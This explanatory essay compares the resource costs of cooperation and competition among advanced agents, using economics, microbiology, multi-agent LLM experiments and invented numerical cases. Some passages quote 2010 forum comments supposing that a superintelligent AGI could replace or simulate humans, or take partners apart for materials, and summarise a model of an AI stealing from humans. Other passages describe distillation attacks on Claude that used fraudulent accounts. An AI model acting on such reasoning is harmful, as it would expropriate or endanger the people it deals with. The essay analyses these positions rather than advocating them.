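# Is cooperation more resource-efficient than competition among advanced agents?

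## The claim and what must be measured to judge it

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a firm or an AI system. Agents cooperate when they coordinate their actions or share their abilities under a plan that should benefit each of them. They compete when they pursue goals that they cannot all reach, by racing, outbidding or fighting one another. Economists and biologists have long studied both behaviors, and writers on artificial intelligence have since considered them in machines that might match or surpass human abilities. Some of these writers expect such machines to cooperate with one another, and possibly with people, because cooperation would let the machines reach their goals with fewer resources.

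Resource efficiency here means the value that agents produce from a given amount of energy, computing, material and time. If cooperation is more resource-efficient than competition among advanced agents, people have a reason to expect peaceful conduct from a very capable AI system even if nobody has managed to teach it to care about others. This important conclusion depends on a comparison of resource use that is rarely written out.

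### Why cooperation might cost less

A capacity is a skill, tool, store of knowledge or piece of equipment that lets an agent do a kind of work. An agent that lacks a capacity another agent has can respond in three ways. It can build or learn the capacity itself, and the resources it spends doing so are the reproduction cost. It can try to seize the capacity, in which case both agents spend resources on attack and defence and may destroy what they are fighting over. Or it can make an arrangement with the holder, and the resources it spends on finding the holder, communicating, checking the work, bargaining and enforcing the agreement are the coordination cost.

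If coordination takes fewer resources than building or fighting, an agent that is good at pursuing its goals will coordinate, even if it doesn't like its partner, share its partner's aims or fear punishment. Greater capability should strengthen this effect, because a more capable agent is less likely to overlook a chance to save resources.

In *Creating a Cooperative Future*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) described how conflict could waste resources among intelligent entities that can alter their own physical structure. Left alone, such an entity would tend towards a compact shape that uses little energy. When two of them come into conflict, each has reason to make itself so complicated that the other must waste resources on sensing, modelling and competing with it. Omohundro called the result "Mutually Assured Distraction". It uses up resources on all sides, so all sides have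 an incentive to look for an alternative. This is a theoretical sketch, and it supports something narrower than cooperation. The alternative in the talk was "peaceful coexistence", and two agents that stop fighting may simply leave each other alone, each building whatever it needs. The case for cooperation also requires showing that building takes a lot of resources.

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, describe a 2008 paper in which Waser made a more sweeping version of the claim. He argued that human-friendly artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks, is essentially inevitable because greater intelligence goes with greater cooperation. Waser drew on evolutionary and human history, and on more abstract points such as the economic viability of cooperating over not cooperating. Goertzel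 and Pitt doubted that anyone could guarantee friendliness and instead proposed ways to improve the odds, including creating a mutually supportive community of AGIs. History is an uncertain guide here because the efficiency argument depends heavily on copying being hard, and no human society could copy its neighbour's craftsmen at will.

### An exchange in 2010

Copying was the main objection when the argument came up on LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality and AI. The discussion was prompted by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's essay of 29 October 2010, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Its "Scary Idea", in the version of the essay on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies website, was that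 anyone who succeeds in building advanced AGI is highly likely to bring the human race to an involuntary end. Goertzel thought the argument made sense given its premises, but he did not accept them. By the next day, a LessWrong post had linked to the essay, and a long discussion followed in the comments.

One commenter argued that intelligence beyond a certain point requires empathy, because the consequences of lacking it are too severe. Another asked how much empathy the first had for an E. coli bacterium. The first commenter said none, because one cannot play positive-sum games with a bacterium. (A positive-sum game is an interaction that creates a net gain, so everyone in it can come out ahead.) But an AGI could play such games with humans for a potentially infinite time, the commenter argued, and would be "missing out on tremendous opportunities" if it gave them up for a finite short-term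 gain. The commenter granted that humanity could not punish a sufficiently powerful AGI, whose only penalty would be the opportunities it missed.

The other side asked why an AGI should cooperate with something that can do only what the AGI can already do itself. "If I need humans, I can just make some," one participant wrote, adding that it would be even better to replace them with something more efficient that does not complain or rebel. Someone else said that an AI could simulate humans for less energy than it takes to keep the human race alive.

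In response, the defender of cooperation restated the case, arguing that an AGI should cooperate if doing so takes fewer resources overall, including time and the gaining of knowledge, than doing the task itself. The defender also asked how many resources it takes to make humans compared with how useful they are. An opponent replied that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might use more resources asking slow-thinking humans for something and waiting for the result than doing the job alone. Commenters also discussed trade between unequal agents, and whether a powerful agent would rather take its partner apart for materials than deal with it.

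The commenters talked about empathy, but their underlying disagreement was about two quantities, the reproduction cost and the coordination cost, and they gave no figures for either. Appealing to endless games does not make those figures unnecessary, because repetition multiplies whatever an agent gains or loses in each round by cooperating with a given partner. If an AGI does worse with humans than with partners it makes itself, an endless future with humans increases its loss, since the partners it makes can also keep playing forever. Endless repetition favours existing partners only if they are hard to replace, and the commenters disagreed about whether humans would be.

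### Three claims in one

The claim that cooperation is more efficient can mean three things. The first is that agents who cooperate use fewer resources in total to get the same results. The second is that each agent does better by cooperating than it would otherwise. The third is that both of these are true of all advanced agents, whatever their goals, strength or circumstances, which is what people mean when they call cooperation "fundamentally" more efficient.

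Cooperation can lower total resource use and still leave some agents worse off. Two workshops that pool their tools may halve their combined expenses, yet one owner may end up poorer from doing most of the lending and repairing. That owner has good reason to refuse, however large the combined saving. Even if cooperation benefits both owners in this case, it may not benefit both in another. A universal claim needs an argument that covers every case, and one sound counterexample refutes it.

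In the comments on *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, someone offered human psychopaths as a counterexample, since they lack empathy and seem to do all right. The defender of cooperation replied that psychopaths are not intelligent enough, and do not live long enough, for the consequences to become severe. That may be true, but the defender did not say how intelligent an agent must be, so any existing counterexample can be dismissed as not intelligent enough.

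More recent work gives two better reasons to doubt that the claim holds everywhere. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that an extremely capable task solver is unlikely to be cooperative if it is built using the dominant approach in AI research. Under that approach, the system learns to treat the world as a fixed, external source of feedback. Once people use the system, the world changes in response to it, and what it learned from past data no longer fits. This is a position paper, so it cannot settle how often such a system would fail to cooperate. But it does expose the cost argument's assumption that an agent skilled at tasks is equally skilled at reaching and keeping agreements with others who react to it. If that assumption is wrong, agents may fail to cooperate even when cooperation would save resources.

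Calculation alone does not guarantee cooperation either. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI system that gives no weight to human welfare and can either buy what it wants from humans or steal it. Whether it trades, steals only some of what humans have or takes everything depends on how patient it is and on whether humans can punish it or flee to a rival. Thompson is optimistic because the worst outcome requires several conditions to hold at once, but an outcome that depends on such conditions does not follow simply from an agent being advanced.

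### Two agents, two capacities and four arrangements

Numbers make it easier to keep the claims apart. The following case is invented, and its figures measure nothing in the world.

In each round, agents A and B each want to complete a project worth 150. Every project needs two capacities, X and Y. A has X and B has Y. Running a capacity costs 10 per project, so each project costs 20 to run. An agent can reproduce the capacity it lacks for 60. If the agents share their capacities instead, coordination costs each of them 15. They must renew capacities every round, which means that A cannot build Y once and keep it but has to pay another 60 for the next project. (The upkeep of the capacity that an agent started with is part of the 10 for running it.)

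Suppose first that A and B work separately, each building whatever it needs and neither helping nor hindering the other. A spends 20 on running the two capacities and 60 on reproducing Y, and has 150 − 80 = 70 left. B is in the same position with X. If they cooperate, each spends 20 on running and 15 on coordination, and has 115 left. They finish the same two projects either way, but cooperation cuts their total spending from 160 to 70. Their resource efficiency, measured as value per unit spent, rises from about 1.9 to about 4.3.

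A single agent could also do all the work. If it had both capacities and all the information, it would not need to reproduce anything or coordinate with anyone, so the two projects would use only the 40 needed to run X and Y.

| Arrangement | Running | Reproduction | Coordination | Total outlay | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent with X and Y | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 260 |
| Cooperation | 40 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 230 |
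| Separate work | 40 | 120 | 0 | 160 | 140 |

Competition has no row because the resources it uses depend on what the agents compete over and how. If A and B each build what they need and also use 20 to obstruct each other, they use 200 in total for the same two projects. If they compete for a prize that only one of them can have, the resources the loser uses may produce nothing. But rivalry can also drive agents to find better methods, and a fair account would have to include that gain.

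The table also shows why comparing a team of AI agents with a single agent on the same task is not enough to judge whether the agents ought to cooperate. In the invented case, the single agent would use 40 and the team 70. The difference of 30 is exactly what A and B use to coordinate, which is useful to know. But a researcher also needs to know what A and B would use if they didn't cooperate, whether that is the 160 for separate work or the unknown amount for a contest.

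A single agent is also not always available. When X belongs to one firm and Y to another, or when two AI systems serve owners with different aims, somebody would first have to merge them or build a replacement that has both capacities and serves both parties. Until then, the agents can only cooperate, work separately or compete. If the team outperformed a single agent, that might show that two agents with different capacities do more than one, but it still wouldn't show what the two would have achieved as rivals.

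### What a deal has to offer

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has three terms for describing whether each agent gains.

An agent's *outside option* is what it can get without making a deal. For A and B, this is 70 each, as long as the alternative is separate work. The *joint surplus* is the agents' total gain from cooperating minus their total gain otherwise, here 230 − 140 = 90. If the joint surplus is positive, some division of the gains would leave both agents better off, but they may not agree on one. Suppose B demands a fee for the use of Y. At a fee of 30, A has 85 left and B has 145, so both do better than they would alone. At a fee of 50, A has only 65 left and should refuse the deal, even though the joint surplus is still 90. The highest fee A can accept without loss is 45.

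Both terms depend on the alternative to the deal. If A expects that refusing would lead to a ruinous fight instead of separate work, its outside option falls well below 70 and it will accept a fee of 50 or more. A deal can therefore be poor for A and still leave each agent better off, because the alternative is so bad. Anyone who reports that an agent gained by cooperating should say what the agent would have had otherwise.

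An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that an agent that spends 15 on coordination and then finds no willing partner must still build the missing capacity, so it ends the round with 150 − 20 − 60 − 15 = 55. If both agents try to cooperate, each expects 115, and an agent that switched to working alone would get only 70, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Working separately is also an equilibrium, because if B works alone, A gets 70 by working alone and 55 by trying to cooperate.

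A and B can thus remain at 70 each, round after round, even though both know that 115 is within reach. Trivedi and colleagues have such situations in mind when they define cooperation as a process of equilibrium selection, in which actors who depend on one another settle on one of several stable patterns. The calculation also assumes that the agents have no other choices. The result would change if B could use X for its own project and then withhold Y.

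### The first test

The saving in the invented case does not depend on most of its numbers. Let *V* be the value of a project, *r* the cost of running one capacity, *R* the reproduction cost and *C* the coordination cost for each agent. Then each agent has left:

- under separate work, *V* − 2*r* − *R*
- under cooperation, *V* − 2*r* − *C*

Subtracting the upper line from the lower gives *R* − *C*. The value of the project and the cost of running the capacities cancel because they are the same in both arrangements. As a first test, then, cooperation saves resources when the coordination cost is below the reproduction cost. For A and B, the saving is 60 − 15 = 45 each, or 90 in total. If the coordination cost were 60 each, cooperating would save nothing, and if it were higher, working separately would use fewer resources.

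The sceptics of 2010 held that *R* is close to zero for a sufficiently powerful AGI and suspected that *C* is large when its partners are slow. If they were right on both counts, the AGI would save nothing by working with humans. Their opponent needed *R* to be large, and asked how many resources it takes to make a human but did not propose an answer. An agent's level of intelligence matters to the test only through its effect on *R* and *C*. Greater intelligence may well lower both, and which falls faster is an empirical question. An agent that learns quickly can reproduce capacities with few resources, and it may also be quick to find partners and check their work.

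When the agents' resource use differs, the test applies to their totals, so cooperation saves resources if A and B together use less on coordination than they would on reproduction. Cooperation can pass this test and still leave one agent worse off. Suppose that A has kept good notes on Y and can reproduce it with 10 units, while everything else stays as before. Working separately now takes 30 units for A and 80 for B, or 110 in total, while cooperation takes 70 and so still saves 40. But A has 120 units left if it works alone and 115 if it cooperates, so it will decline unless B makes up the difference. B gains 45 by cooperating, so it can give A anything from 5 to 45 units to take part.

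## Compare using another agent's capacity with reproducing it

In the invented case, A saves 45 per project if reproducing the capacity costs 60, as assumed. The real cost could be closer to 60 or to 5, depending on what the capacity is, how often an agent needs it and how long it lasts.

### Where the saving comes from

Part of the saving comes from not duplicating fixed investments, which are resources an agent spends once however much it then uses the result, such as those needed to design a tool. B has already spent these resources on Y. If A spends them again, the two agents will have two of something when one might have been enough.

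One Y can serve both projects in the same round only if it has enough idle time. When A and B work separately, B runs Y for its own project and leaves it idle for the rest of the round, so running it again for A would add only 10 to total resource use. If B's project kept Y busy for the whole round, A would have to wait or build a second Y.

Agents can also save resources through practice. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described a workman untrained in pin-making and unfamiliar with its machinery, who could hardly make one pin in a day and certainly not twenty. Ten men in a small workshop, who divided the job into separate operations, could make more than 48,000 pins a day, or over 4,800 each. Smith credited the dexterity that comes from repeating one task, the time saved by not switching between tasks, and the machines that people invent when they focus on a single operation.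 The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of dividing labour, because the lone workman lacked training and machinery as well as colleagues.

The first test changes if agents improve with practice. Suppose that A and B each specialise in one capacity and learn to run it with 8 units instead of 10. Running a project then takes 16 units under cooperation and 20 under separate work, so each agent saves 49 instead of 45. If *r′* is the amount needed to run a capacity after practice, the saving per project is *R* − *C* + 2(*r* − *r′*). Specialising can therefore save resources even when reproducing a capacity takes few of them. It can do so even when one agent is better at everything, which economists explain by comparative advantage. But this extra saving lasts only while the skill stays with whoever practised it. An AI system's developer can often copy what the system has learned into another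 system, which a pin-maker cannot do with his dexterity.

Smith also saw that the extent of the market limits specialisation, which AdamSmithWorks' *Guidebook to the Wealth of Nations* places at the centre of his opening chapters. His example was a nailer who could make 300,000 nails a year but could not sell even 1,000, a single day's work, in the remote Scottish Highlands. Where demand is that low, a specialist sits idle, and people do many jobs for themselves. The same reasoning gives a heavy user a reason to build its own Y instead of sharing one. If A alone has enough projects to keep a Y busy, it can spread the cost of building one over all of them.

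### Whether to make or buy

Firms face A's choice, which economists call the make-or-buy decision, whenever they need a part or a service. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why anyone organises a firm when, according to the economics of the time, prices coordinate production without central control. He answered that using the market has costs. Dourado's later summary of the paper, also titled *The Nature of the Firm*, names two of them: finding out the relevant prices and negotiating contracts that provide for every contingency. An entrepreneur who hires people and directs their work expects this to take fewer resources than buying the same work in the market.

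One can find a transaction cost behind almost any arrangement after the fact, so the argument needs to make predictions in advance. Williamson (2009) made this complaint in his Nobel Prize lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, and tried to predict when firms would buy and when they would make. His main variable was asset specificity, the degree to which an asset loses productive value when its owner moves it to another use or customer. A delivery van is a generic asset, while a mould that stamps the door panel of one car model is a specific one. Williamson expected firms to buy services that rely on generic assets, since a buyer who dislikes one supplier's terms can go to another. He expected firms to be more likely to own an asset the more specific it was.

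Buying a service that needs a specific asset causes trouble after the first contract is awarded. Many suppliers may bid for that contract, but the winner then makes the mould and learns the customer's requirements, so at renewal its rivals would have to start from nothing. The original contract gives limited protection, because people cannot foresee everything and every complex contract therefore has gaps. When something unexpected happens and the stakes are high, the supplier can use a gap to demand better terms. The customer has some power too, since the supplier cannot sell those door panels to anyone else.

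In the invented case, suppose A relies on B for so long that it loses familiarity with how Y works, and its reproduction cost rises from 60 to 100. Working alone would now leave A with 150 − 20 − 100 = 30, so the highest fee it can accept without loss rises from 45 to 85. A higher fee only transfers resources from A to B, but precautions against it use resources up. If A spends 20 a round keeping in practice with Y so that B cannot raise the fee, the joint saving falls from 90 to 70. An agent that expects bad treatment may build its own Y at the outset, which eliminates the joint saving.

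Williamson mentioned remedies including longer contracts backed by credible commitments, and redesigning the product to need less specialised equipment, at some loss of performance. Researchers had run more than 800 empirical tests of transaction cost economics by 2006, and the results broadly supported his predictions. The tests show which arrangements firms choose, but they don't measure how many resources those choices save.

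A firm can also buy its supplier. This puts X and Y under one owner without anyone building a second Y, apparently for the single agent's outlay of 40, but it weakens the incentives that kept both sides careful. Williamson explained that firms therefore cannot gain indefinitely by buying suppliers. If the new owner promised to step in only when that would help, and both sides kept their promises, the merged firm could never do worse than the two separate ones. But the owner controls the accounts and can shift the supplier's earnings to itself, the supplier's managers can neglect equipment they no longer own, and neither side can easily prove what the other has done.

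### What microbes stop making for themselves

Evolution offers a test of whether organisms gain by not reproducing what others provide. In *The Black Queen Hypothesis*, Morris, Lenski and Zinser (2012) proposed that microbes tend to lose functions that their neighbours perform. The name comes from the card game Hearts, in which players try to avoid the queen of spades, but someone must end up with it. In a microbial community, the equivalent is a function that uses resources, that the community needs, and that "leaks", meaning some of the benefit reaches nearby cells whether or not they contribute.

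The paper's main example is *Prochlorococcus*, a tiny photosynthetic bacterium that is among the most abundant organisms in the ocean. Sunlight acting on organic matter in seawater produces hydrogen peroxide, which damages cells. Most of the related *Synechococcus* strains have a gene for an enzyme that breaks peroxide down, but no sequenced *Prochlorococcus* has it, most likely because an ancestor lost it. The enzyme contains a lot of iron, so a cell without the enzyme needs about 0.2% less. The saving is tiny, but iron limits growth in much of the ocean. If the saving makes cells grow 0.2% faster and they double about once a day, the descendants of one mutant would make up 99% of a world population of 10²⁵ cells in under 125 years.

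The mutant spreads as long as its benefit, *B*, exceeds *C*, which here is the growth it loses for lack of protection. In the simplest version of the model, an unprotected cell cannot grow at all, and *C* is the fraction of the necessary protection that the cell goes without. With *B* at 0.2%, the surroundings must therefore supply at least 99.8% of the protection. As cells without the gene multiply and the "helpers" that still have it become rare, protection falls short, and losing the gene stops being an advantage. The model predicts a large population that depends on a small number of helpers. The same reasoning might explain why fewer than 1% of the ocean's cyanobacteria convert nitrogen gas into a form that living things can use, a very resource-intensive process on which many communities rely.

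*Prochlorococcus* depends heavily on other microbes to remove hydrogen peroxide. Morris, Johnson and colleagues filtered the microbes out of surface water from 11 places in the Atlantic and Pacific and left the water in sunlight for a day (*Dependence of the Cyanobacterium Prochlorococcus on Hydrogen Peroxide Scavenging Microbes for Growth*, 2011). Peroxide rose from around 0.1 micromolar to an average of 0.8, enough to kill *Prochlorococcus* cultures. Levels seen in the open ocean, below 0.2 micromolar, did the cultures little harm.

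This is not cooperation as defined earlier, because the helpers follow no plan and receive nothing in return. They break down peroxide to protect themselves, and their neighbours benefit because it passes easily through cell membranes. *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities* likewise describes "only passive helpers". *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress* reports that competing photosynthetic plankton also break down peroxide. Coordination therefore uses almost no resources, which makes sharing easier here than among agents that must find partners and negotiate.

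Later experiments confirm that cells can gain by losing a function, but show that the gain depends on a supply of what they no longer make. D'Souza and Kost (2016), in *Experimental Evolution of Metabolic Dependency in Bacteria*, grew eight populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* for 2,000 generations with all 20 amino acids in the medium. By the end, six of the eight contained strains that could no longer make some amino acids, although these strains made up at most 7.5% of a population. The strains outcompeted their ancestor when the amino acids were present and lost to it when they were absent.

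In *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities*, Ramesh, Fara and colleagues (2026) tested whether cells that cannot make an amino acid can get enough of it from their neighbours' leakage. They placed *E. coli* cells that could not make one amino acid among normal cells and tracked each cell's growth under a microscope. When the medium contained the missing amino acid, the dependent cells grew slightly faster than normal ones, at 0.90 per hour against 0.84. When they relied on leakage alone, they grew at 0.23 per hour against 0.70, and more slowly still when they clustered together and depleted the same small supply. The team estimated that leakage would have to be about 25 times higher for dependence to be an advantage. The experiment shows that having a capable neighbour does not guarantee getting enough of what it makes, though it covered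 only one species and short-term growth, and other communities may leak more.

A partner may also stop supplying as much over time. Lu, Entwistle and colleagues (2024), in *Coevolution of marine phytoplankton and Alteromonas bacteria in response to pCO2*, grew *Prochlorococcus* with a helper bacterium for roughly 500 generations. The evolved bacteria were worse helpers than their ancestors, while *Prochlorococcus* coped better without help. Dependence deepened in another long-running pair, a yeast and a bacterium that lived by exchanging two amino acids. According to *Enhanced metabolic entanglement emerges during the evolution of an interkingdom microbial community*, the evolved yeast, unlike the ancestral yeast, still grew better with its partner after researchers restored its ability to make the amino acid it lacked. Restoring that one function no longer made the yeast independent, much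 as the resources A needed to reproduce the capacity rose from 60 to 100 in the example above.

### When the capacity is software

An agent that obtains another's program, or the weights of its AI model (the numbers set by training), can have the same capacity for little more than the resources needed to store and transfer a file. Suppose that each agent in the invented case uses 5 instead of 60 to reproduce the capacity it lacks. Working separately then leaves each with 150 − 20 − 5 = 125, while cooperating still leaves each with 115. The pair use 50 in total by copying and 70 by cooperating. The sceptics of 2010 were right about such a case, and more intelligence or goodwill would not change it unless coordination also took fewer resources.

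How close real AI systems come to this depends partly on what their owners release. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) notes that anyone with sufficiently capable hardware can then run the models. If the owner keeps the weights secret, a rival can still try distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

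Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) cites a result from the developers of Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They reported that training small models by distillation from a large one took roughly a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and gave better results. A tenth of 60 would be 6, well below the 15 needed for coordination. But the figure compares two ways of doing one stage of training. The developers also owned the large model, so the small ones could learn from the probabilities it assigned to each possible next token, while a rival that sees only finished text has less to learn from.

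Rivals have still tried to copy another model's capabilities on a large scale. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said competitors could acquire capabilities this way in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently. By October 2026, Anthropic's accusations covered four firms and at least 44.8 million exchanges, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank.

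It is harder to say how much capability the copiers gained from those exchanges. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 of them, and *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, judged that this would have a negligible effect on the company's next model. SCSP found that Chinese models had come much closer to American ones on benchmarks, but cautioned that such scores cannot separate the effects of distillation from those of Chinese firms' own engineering. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release, which suggests that copies become outdated as the original improves, so copiers have to keep returning to it.

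The owner can make copying harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Their main target was Claude's written reasoning, which is especially useful for training another model. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that they were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of it. The cost of a finished copy may not have risen in proportion. Copiers can also get data elsewhere, and Tom's Hardware reports that some buy logs of other people's conversations held through legitimate accounts. Anthropic acknowledged that the defence meant turning away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

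Defences of this kind can make cooperation the better choice for each agent while raising the resources they use together. Suppose A and B each spend 5 a round on protection that pushes the other's copying cost from 5 back to 60. Cooperation now leaves each with 110 and separate work only 65, so both should share. Yet they use 80 in total, when free copying would have used 50. Someone who saw only that A and B preferred to cooperate would miss that protection had created the preference. (Free copying might also leave nobody willing to pay for developing the next capacity, a cost that the example leaves out.)

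Other resources are hard to copy whatever their owners do. A copied model still needs chips and electricity. A hospital's records stay private unless someone grants access, a banking licence belongs to the firm that holds it, and two machines cannot occupy the same site. If Y includes a permission that A cannot obtain at any price, A cannot finish its project alone, so its outside option falls to zero and the highest fee it can accept rises from 45 to 115. When software is easy to copy, agents therefore have less reason to share programs and more reason to deal with whoever controls the machines, data, permissions and places that the programs need.

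### When the capacity lasts

So far, the invented case has assumed that A must build Y again in every round, but much equipment and most knowledge last longer. If a Y that costs 60 serves five projects, it costs 12 per project, which is less than the coordination cost of 15. Over five rounds, A spends 160 by building Y once and working alone, and 175 by cooperating. Separate work is again less expensive, even though building Y still costs 60.

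The result depends on how many projects A will have. If it has only two before its needs change, Y uses 30 units of resources per project, and sharing uses less. At four projects, the two arrangements use the same amount. An agent with steady work has more reason to own a capacity than one that needs it occasionally, even if the two are equally capable.

Agreements can also last, and a fair comparison has to allow for that. Suppose that of the 15 each agent uses for coordination, 10 goes into finding the partner and settling terms, which happens only once, and the other 5 recurs with each project. Over five projects, each agent then uses 10 + 25 = 35 for coordination, or 7 per project, and cooperation takes fewer resources than even the durable Y.

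| Version of the case | Reproduction cost per project | Coordination cost per project | Left to each agent by separate work | Left to each agent by cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 15 | 70 | 115 |
| Cheap copy | 5 | 15 | 125 | 115 |
| Capacity lasts five projects | 12 | 15 | 118 | 115 |
| Capacity and agreement both last five projects | 12 | 7 | 118 | 123 |

The gaps in the last two rows are only 3 and 5 per project. When capacities last, a modest error in estimating the resources that coordination takes is enough to change which option uses fewer resources.

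## Measure what coordination costs

In the invented case, each agent spends 15 on coordination because the example stipulates it. For real agents somebody has to measure the amount, and conflicting interests get in the way. When two firms run up a large bill by working together, part of it may pay for lawyers and precautions that they would not need if they wanted the same thing. Researchers can remove this part by giving several AI agents one shared goal. Whatever the agents then lose by working as a team comes from dividing the job, passing messages and fitting the results together. (Agents that serve different users may lose more, since they can also disagree about what to do.)

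Most of these experiments compare the team with a single agent that has all the information. They therefore measure the overhead of coordination, but not the resources the agents would have used working separately. Coordination can take extra tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. If the researchers hold the number of tokens fixed, the team gets worse results instead.

### One job, five arrangements

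Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared 260 configurations. Each combined one of nine language models with one of six sets of tasks and one of five arrangements:

- a single agent, which works through the task in one sequence
- independent agents, which work without contact and whose answers a program joins together unchecked
- a centralised team, in which one agent, the orchestrator, hands out the work, checks it and combines it
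- a decentralised team, whose members all message one another in rounds until they agree
- a hybrid team, which has an orchestrator but also lets the workers message one another

All five had the same tools, instructions and computing limit, so the members of a team had to share the computing that a single agent could use alone. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and the most capable were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

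| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Change with a centralised team | Change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Planning in a game | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's success rate. In financial analysis, for example, a centralised team raised that rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. The task is easy to divide. One agent can read regulatory news while another studies company filings and a third works out the effect on operations, and none has to wait for the others. The single agent did these jobs one after another and explored each less fully.

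The planning tasks come from the game Minecraft. To craft a diorite wall, an agent looks up the recipe, places six blocks and crafts the wall, and each step depends on the one before. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. Messages between the agents used computation that a single agent would have spent on planning.

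Decentralised teams did best in web research (+9.2%) and office work (+5.6%). Across all kinds of team and task, teamwork lowered success by an average of 0.3%, but that average is of little use for choosing an arrangement for a particular job.

Teams also used more of the common ceiling. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a turn being one step of reasoning and response, while a centralised team took 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Per token, the single agent succeeded 1.6 times as often as the independent agents and five times as often as the hybrid teams. The number of turns grew faster than the team did. For *n* agents, Kim and colleagues fitted the formula

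turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

which gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They concluded that beyond three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each member too little to reason with.

Some of this overhead went to checking. Errors of omission, in which an agent ignores something already established, fell from a baseline of 15.8–25.2% to 8.3% in centralised teams, where the orchestrator combined the workers' findings. But more elaborate coordination caused new errors. Misread messages and conflicting assignments occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

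The finding that stood up best to statistical checks is that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of tasks, because there is less left to gain and coordination still uses resources. In a check on the software and command-line tasks, this threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of cases. The published version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), calls the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. Some results for single tasks went against it. Decentralised teams did slightly better than the single agent in office work, even though the single agent was far above the threshold. In command-line work, the single agent was well below it, yet centralised teams had a fifth fewer successes.

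Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict success from 20 parameters. It explains about 37% of the variation among configurations it was not fitted to. A much simpler model, which uses only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%, so detailed measurements of messages, overlap and overhead add almost nothing to a forecast of the success rate. The full model is better at picking the best arrangement. It did so in 87% of the cases held back for testing, compared with 54% for a model based on ability alone. However, those cases came from the same six sets of tasks, and success on an unfamiliar kind of task remained hard to predict.

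### Why a message cannot beat the full context

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why teams struggle against a single agent on equal terms. (LLMs are large language models, and multi-hop reasoning links several facts to reach an answer.) An agent's context is everything it can read when it answers, including its own earlier reasoning. In a team, one agent turns its context into a message, and another agent answers from that message.

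The argument uses mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. According to a theorem called the data processing inequality,

*I*(answer; context) ≥ *I*(answer; message)

as long as the sender makes the message from the context and nothing else. A summary can leave out a clue, but it cannot contain a clue about the answer that its source lacked.

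The same conclusion follows from what the single agent could do. It could write the message for itself, ignore everything else, and answer exactly as the second agent would have. So if it uses its context perfectly, its error rate is never higher than that of a team working from messages about that context.

The guarantee doesn't hold if the team has information that is not in the context, for instance because one member can open a file that the single agent cannot. It also ignores differences in computation, so a team that uses more tokens may come closer to the best possible answer than a single agent that uses fewer. Real language models also overlook facts in the middle of long documents and can be misled by irrelevant ones. The full context still holds at least as much information as the message, but the part the agent uses may hold less.

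Tran and Kiela gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same cap on thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. They tested Qwen3, a version of DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Gemini 2.5. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent answered 41.8% of questions correctly on average, and the best kind of team, a debate, answered 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the scores were closer, at 42.6% for the single agent and 42.3% for the best team. Teams led only at 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning in any arrangement.

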